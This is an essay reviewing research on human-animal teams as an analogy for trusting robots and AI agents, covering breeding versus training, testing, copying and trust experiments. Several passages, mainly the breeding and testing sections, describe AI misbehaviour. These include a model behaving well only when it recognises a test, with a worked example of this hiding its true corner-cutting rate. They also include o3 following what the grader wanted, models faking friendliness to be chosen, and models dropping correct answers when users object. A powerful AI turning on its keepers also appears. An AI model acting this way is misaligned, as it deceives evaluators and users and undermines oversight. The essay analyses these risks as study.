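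Billings and colleagues concluded that trust in animals and trust in robots depend on many of the same things, such as how predictable the partner is, how well it performs and how much experience the person has with it. But they sorted the animal research using a framework they had already built for robots, which may account for some of the overlap. When the animal research did not mention a factor, such as how often the partner fails, they conjectured that it mattered for animals too. People would also trust a plumber who was predictable and did good work, so the fact that these factors matter for both animals and robots is weak evidence that robots resemble animals in particular.

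Phillips, Ososky and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams*, described a range of human-animal team capabilities that robot designers might aim for. Phillips developed the idea with other colleagues in a 2016 journal paper. Later writers cite it for the claim that trust between teammates depends on how well they communicate and how much they rely on each other. Kapalo, Phillips and Fiore (2016), in *The Application And Extension Of The Human-Animal Team Model*, were still suggesting ways to test the comparison.

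Kate Darling's book *The New Breed* (2021) presents robots as partners that add to what people can do instead of replacing them. Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024) make a similar argument about horses and AI in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, without new data. They suggest that people could supply strategy while AI processes large amounts of data, much as a rider plans while the horse notices small changes around them. Some of their advice, such as supervising a partner that may do something unexpected, is sensible but doesn't depend on the comparison with horses. They also point out that the comparison is weaker for trust, because riders come to trust a horse by learning to predict it, whereas systems such as ChatGPT can be opaque and inconsistent. They propose narrower models, trained for one field, as a partial solution.

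Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025) focus on teams made up of an animal, a person and a machine. In *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, they offer a framework for dividing up the work and apply it to airport security, search and rescue, and guide dogs.

The Army review summarises other people's data, much of it only loosely about trust, and the rest is mainly analogy. Researchers can use an analogy to come up with a good experiment, but they still need to run the experiment.

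### When the machine can talk

Lum (2023), in *Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming*, bases the comparison partly on the premise that neither animals nor robots can tell people things in natural language. Language models have removed that limitation for many machines. A person can give an agent an exact instruction, and the agent can ask what the instruction means or name the problem it has found. Much of what riders know about teaching a signal by pressure and release is therefore unnecessary for giving an agent a task. If an agent refuses and truthfully explains why, the user does not have to search for the reason.

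Cohen and colleagues suggest giving a guide dog team a similar ability. When the dog stopped, a device with a camera would identify the obstacle and tell the handler what it was. The handler could then do much less feeling around with a foot, but the device would report what the camera detected, not what the dog noticed. If the dog stopped for a quiet car and the camera detected only the kerb, the device would say "kerb", and the handler might step into the road. The handler would be safer if it said "I can see a kerb, but I don't know why the dog stopped." A language model's account of its own reasoning can miss the real cause in the same way.

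Language also gives people a new way to influence the machine. The language models that Yao and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers when a user merely objected. Lum, by contrast, expected software agents to be hard to sway, and therefore useful for keeping track of what each member of a team knew.

Lum also suggests thinking of machines as animals because people expect less of animals and so may get less frustrated with them. A machine that talks fluently probably makes people expect human understanding, so lowering their expectations may matter more now than when machines were silent. But the comparison would then be a warning against treating the machine as a person, with little guidance on what to do instead.

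### Breeding and training

Some people compare animals with AI to predict how training will turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare training to natural selection. Selection favoured traits that led people to leave more descendants, yet people use contraception. They argue that a model trained towards one goal may likewise pursue another.

One reply is that training is more like selective breeding. Nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved, but breeders choose which dogs have puppies and how those dogs live, and developers choose a model's texts, tasks and rewards. Breeding has worked fairly well by this standard, since many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. (Supporters of this view also cite the rise in dogs' oxytocin when they look at people, but the evidence for that is weak.)

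Training also gives developers finer control than breeders have. The usual formula for the effect of selection is

change in one generation = heritability × (average of chosen parents − average of population)

If a population of foxes averages 40 out of 100 for tameness, the chosen parents average 60 and heritability is 0.3, the cubs should average 46. The breeder then has to wait for the cubs to grow up, and can work only with the differences that happen to exist among them. Developers adjust a model by gradient descent, which changes each of its internal numbers according to

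new value = old value − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the model's error rises as that number increases. A computer calculates it for every number in the model, often billions of them, and repeats this many times during training. If a model has a bad habit, developers can train on examples of the habit to directly adjust the numbers that produce it, instead of waiting for a model without the habit to turn up.

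A model can also learn ideas that would be very hard to breed into a dog. For example, a good language model can describe what people want from a companion, but a dog's genes contain no such description. However, a model may understand what people want without being motivated to provide it, just as a fraudster may understand honesty without being honest.

Even a successful breed might be a poor guide to a very powerful AI. A dog with superhuman intelligence might still love being looked after, and so replace its owners with others who cared for it better. Human learning resembles gradient descent more than breeding does in one respect, because the brain makes many small adjustments within a lifetime. But breeding is the closer match in another, because breeders, like AI developers, decide what to reward, while people can't choose what their brains find rewarding. Models also sometimes change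 their whole character after training on something narrow, which people rarely do. So even someone who prefers the breeding comparison should put more weight on experiments with models.

Some of those experiments are evidence against the more hopeful version of the comparison, in which a model learns habits that suit its training tasks but does not come to seek reward for its own sake. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 tended to follow whatever it believed the grader wanted, which a fixed habit would not do. Developers who choose a reward may not control what the model learns from it.

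### A favourable sample

Dogs are also an unusually encouraging example, because people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of the world's species, and each took many generations. If people had tried 50 species and succeeded with 10, a survey of domestic animals would include only those 10 and make domestication seem never to fail. Myanmar's timber elephants help correct this impression, because people still have to tame every calf.

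Someone who expects AI to turn out badly could compare it to a lion cub rather than a golden retriever. A cub may be charming while it is small, but once it is strong enough it could kill the person who raised it. To decide which animal AI is more like, we would need to know how it will behave when it is more powerful, which is what we were trying to predict with the comparison.

Developers aren't limited to the species nature provides, and they can discard a model that turns out badly. This is an advantage if they can recognise a bad model. A breeder who keeps the friendliest puppies may misjudge a few, but a puppy is unlikely to act friendly in order to be chosen, as a model might.

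Breeders also began with an animal they could get to know. Wolves already lived in groups and cared for their young, and people could see what frightened them before trying to change them. Even Belyaev's tame foxes came from stock that fur farmers had bred for decades. AI developers start with random numbers, but by the time they begin to shape a model's character, it has learned a great deal about people from their writing. This makes the model less unfamiliar than its random start suggests, though it has also learned about fraud and blackmail from the same writing.

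A puppy will grow up about as capable as its parents, so its breeder knows roughly what it will be able to do, but a new AI model may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could. Developers could reduce this unpredictability by improving abilities and character in small alternating steps and testing the model after each step, though that would slow them down.

### Which lessons the differences weaken

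Shared ancestry helps people read animals, though imperfectly, as with pain in horses. A sad sentence from a model is much weaker evidence of anything like sadness, because the model is drawing on how people write. Lessons about reading faces and heart rates therefore apply to models mainly as general advice to compare independent measures.

Animals also face some of the same dangers as their human partners. Billings and colleagues treat self-preservation as a risk, because a frightened horse may bolt whatever its training. But the same instinct gives a guide dog its own reason to stay out of the road. Guide dogs may be less reliable about branches at head height partly because those branches don't threaten the dog. An AI agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records comes to no harm, so its caution has to come entirely from training or from limits on what it can do. Any lesson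 that relies on an animal's natural caution is therefore weaker for AI, and that caution is part of what makes a guide dog's refusals trustworthy.

Working animals surpass people in particular ways, and people can usually check the result. A handler can't smell the drugs that a dog detects in a car, but can open the boot and look. An AI system may surpass its user at the whole task, including judging how well it was done. The user can still check an answer that is hard to find but easy to test. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 work. A plan to merge two companies has no such test. Dog trainers can also test a dog by hiding a target themselves, so that they know the right answer. This method is less useful for AI systems when the hardest questions are ones that nobody has answered.

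A dog may learn that gloves or a fresh trail mean a hidden target, but there is little reason to think that it behaves well to pass the test. A model may do that, which makes a good test record less reassuring. Suppose an agent cuts corners in 5% of real tasks and 5% of tests it mistakes for real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 160 out of 200 tests, testers should expect to catch it only twice, a rate of 1%. Running thousands more tests of the same kind would not bring their estimate any closer to the true rate of 5%.

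Companies can copy a model but not a dog. If two dogs each miss 20% of the cars with drugs, for unrelated reasons, they will both miss only 4% of those cars. If two copies of one model each miss 20% of the bugs in a program, they may miss nearly all the same ones, so the second copy may add little. Copying also has an advantage, because when one user finds a fault, other users can be warned that their copies probably have it too. *Reimagining trustworthy robot fleets with animal analogies*, which recommends studying how people work with groups of animals, notes that when one robot in a fleet is less reliable than the others, people stop using all of them. That reaction is fairly sensible with identical copies, because they probably share the same faults, but it would be unfair to a pack of dogs.

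Jarrahi and Ahalt also emphasise that a horse and rider learn from each other over years. This may be the hardest lesson to apply to AI. Many models do not change permanently through working with one person, although an agent may keep notes on what its user likes. The user also learns about the agent, but a company can make that knowledge out of date overnight by replacing the model, whereas a guide dog changes gradually as it ages.

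According to Cohen and colleagues, dog handlers in airport security often work only with particular dogs, while X-ray operators rotate among machines because they know what to expect from the equipment. An AI agent is more like the X-ray machine, so a new user can learn from colleagues who use the same model, without needing a year alone with it. After an update, the group could rerun ten old tasks with known correct results and share what has changed.

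### Whether it helps to think of a machine as an animal

A comparison with several flaws might still help people work with machines. Jung, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Great Chain of Agents*, tested this with 341 people who did small paid tasks online, guided by a chatbot. The chatbot introduced itself to some people as a dog, beginning "Woof woof", and to others as a trained professional, a god, an avocado or a book, or it had no identity. People either classified the beaks of birds in pictures or looked up the birds' scientific groups on Wikipedia, then rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5.

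| How the chatbot presented itself | Average trust, classifying pictures | Average trust, looking up birds |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | 3.52 | 3.46 |
| God | 3.67 | 3.50 |
| Trained professional | 3.72 | 3.45 |
| Dog | 3.48 | 3.70 |
| Avocado | 3.64 | 3.48 |
| Book | 3.33 | 3.43 |

None of the differences in trust was statistically significant. The dog ranked second to last for trust in one task and first in the other, which could easily happen by chance. The identity also made no significant difference to how accurately or how fast people worked. People found the dog more engaging to work with than the book, but not significantly more engaging than a chatbot with no identity.

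The test wasn't very demanding, because people did the tasks themselves and the chatbot only handed out questions. Someone who relies on an agent to move customer records has far more reason to think about whether to trust it.

A robot that looks like a dog might be a better candidate. *Designing Man's New Best Friend* (de Visser, Topoglu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at the US Air Force Academy in which 29 students each spent ten minutes with Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The researchers told some students that it was a puppy in training, called it Kipling or Bernard, and referred to it as "he". They told the others that it was a robot called Aibo. Students who met the "puppy" praised it more, used its name more and interacted with it in more varied ways. But the two groups did not differ significantly in any of their ratings of it, including how trustworthy they found it.

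The students who met the puppy were also given a personal name for it and told that it was still learning, so the animal comparison may not be what made them friendlier. With 18 students in one group and 11 in the other, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on trust. However, De Visser and colleagues cite earlier research in which describing Aibo's role differently did increase trust.

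Across the whole experiment, average trust rose from 4.57 out of 10 before the students used Aibo to 5.57 afterwards, even though Aibo carried out only 55% of their commands correctly. The rise may have been reasonable if the students had expected Aibo to do even worse, but it shows why more trust isn't necessarily a good result. A useful comparison would bring people's trust in a machine closer to its actual reliability.

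Comparing an AI to a person can affect how users react to it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment in which 260 people used what seemed to be an AI chatbot but was secretly a person typing. The researchers varied the chatbot's description but kept its performance the same. The more competent the description made it sound, the less willing people were to keep using it. Yet people who hadn't tried the chatbot were more attracted to descriptions that sounded competent and warm. The drop in users' willingness fits Lum's idea that low expectations prevent disappointment, but the study tested comparisons with people rather than animals, and being willing to use a chatbot is different from knowing when it will fail.

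No published experiment seems to have tested whether thinking of a machine as an animal helps people predict what it will do. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by telling one group to think of an agent as a capable horse that may shy at unfamiliar things, showing a second group ten of the agent's real mistakes, and telling a third group nothing. Everyone would then estimate the agent's chance of success on 40 new tasks, and the researchers would score the estimates against the results. The horse comparison should have to produce more accurate estimates than both the list of mistakes and no advice, because a developer could put either the comparison or the list in the instructions.
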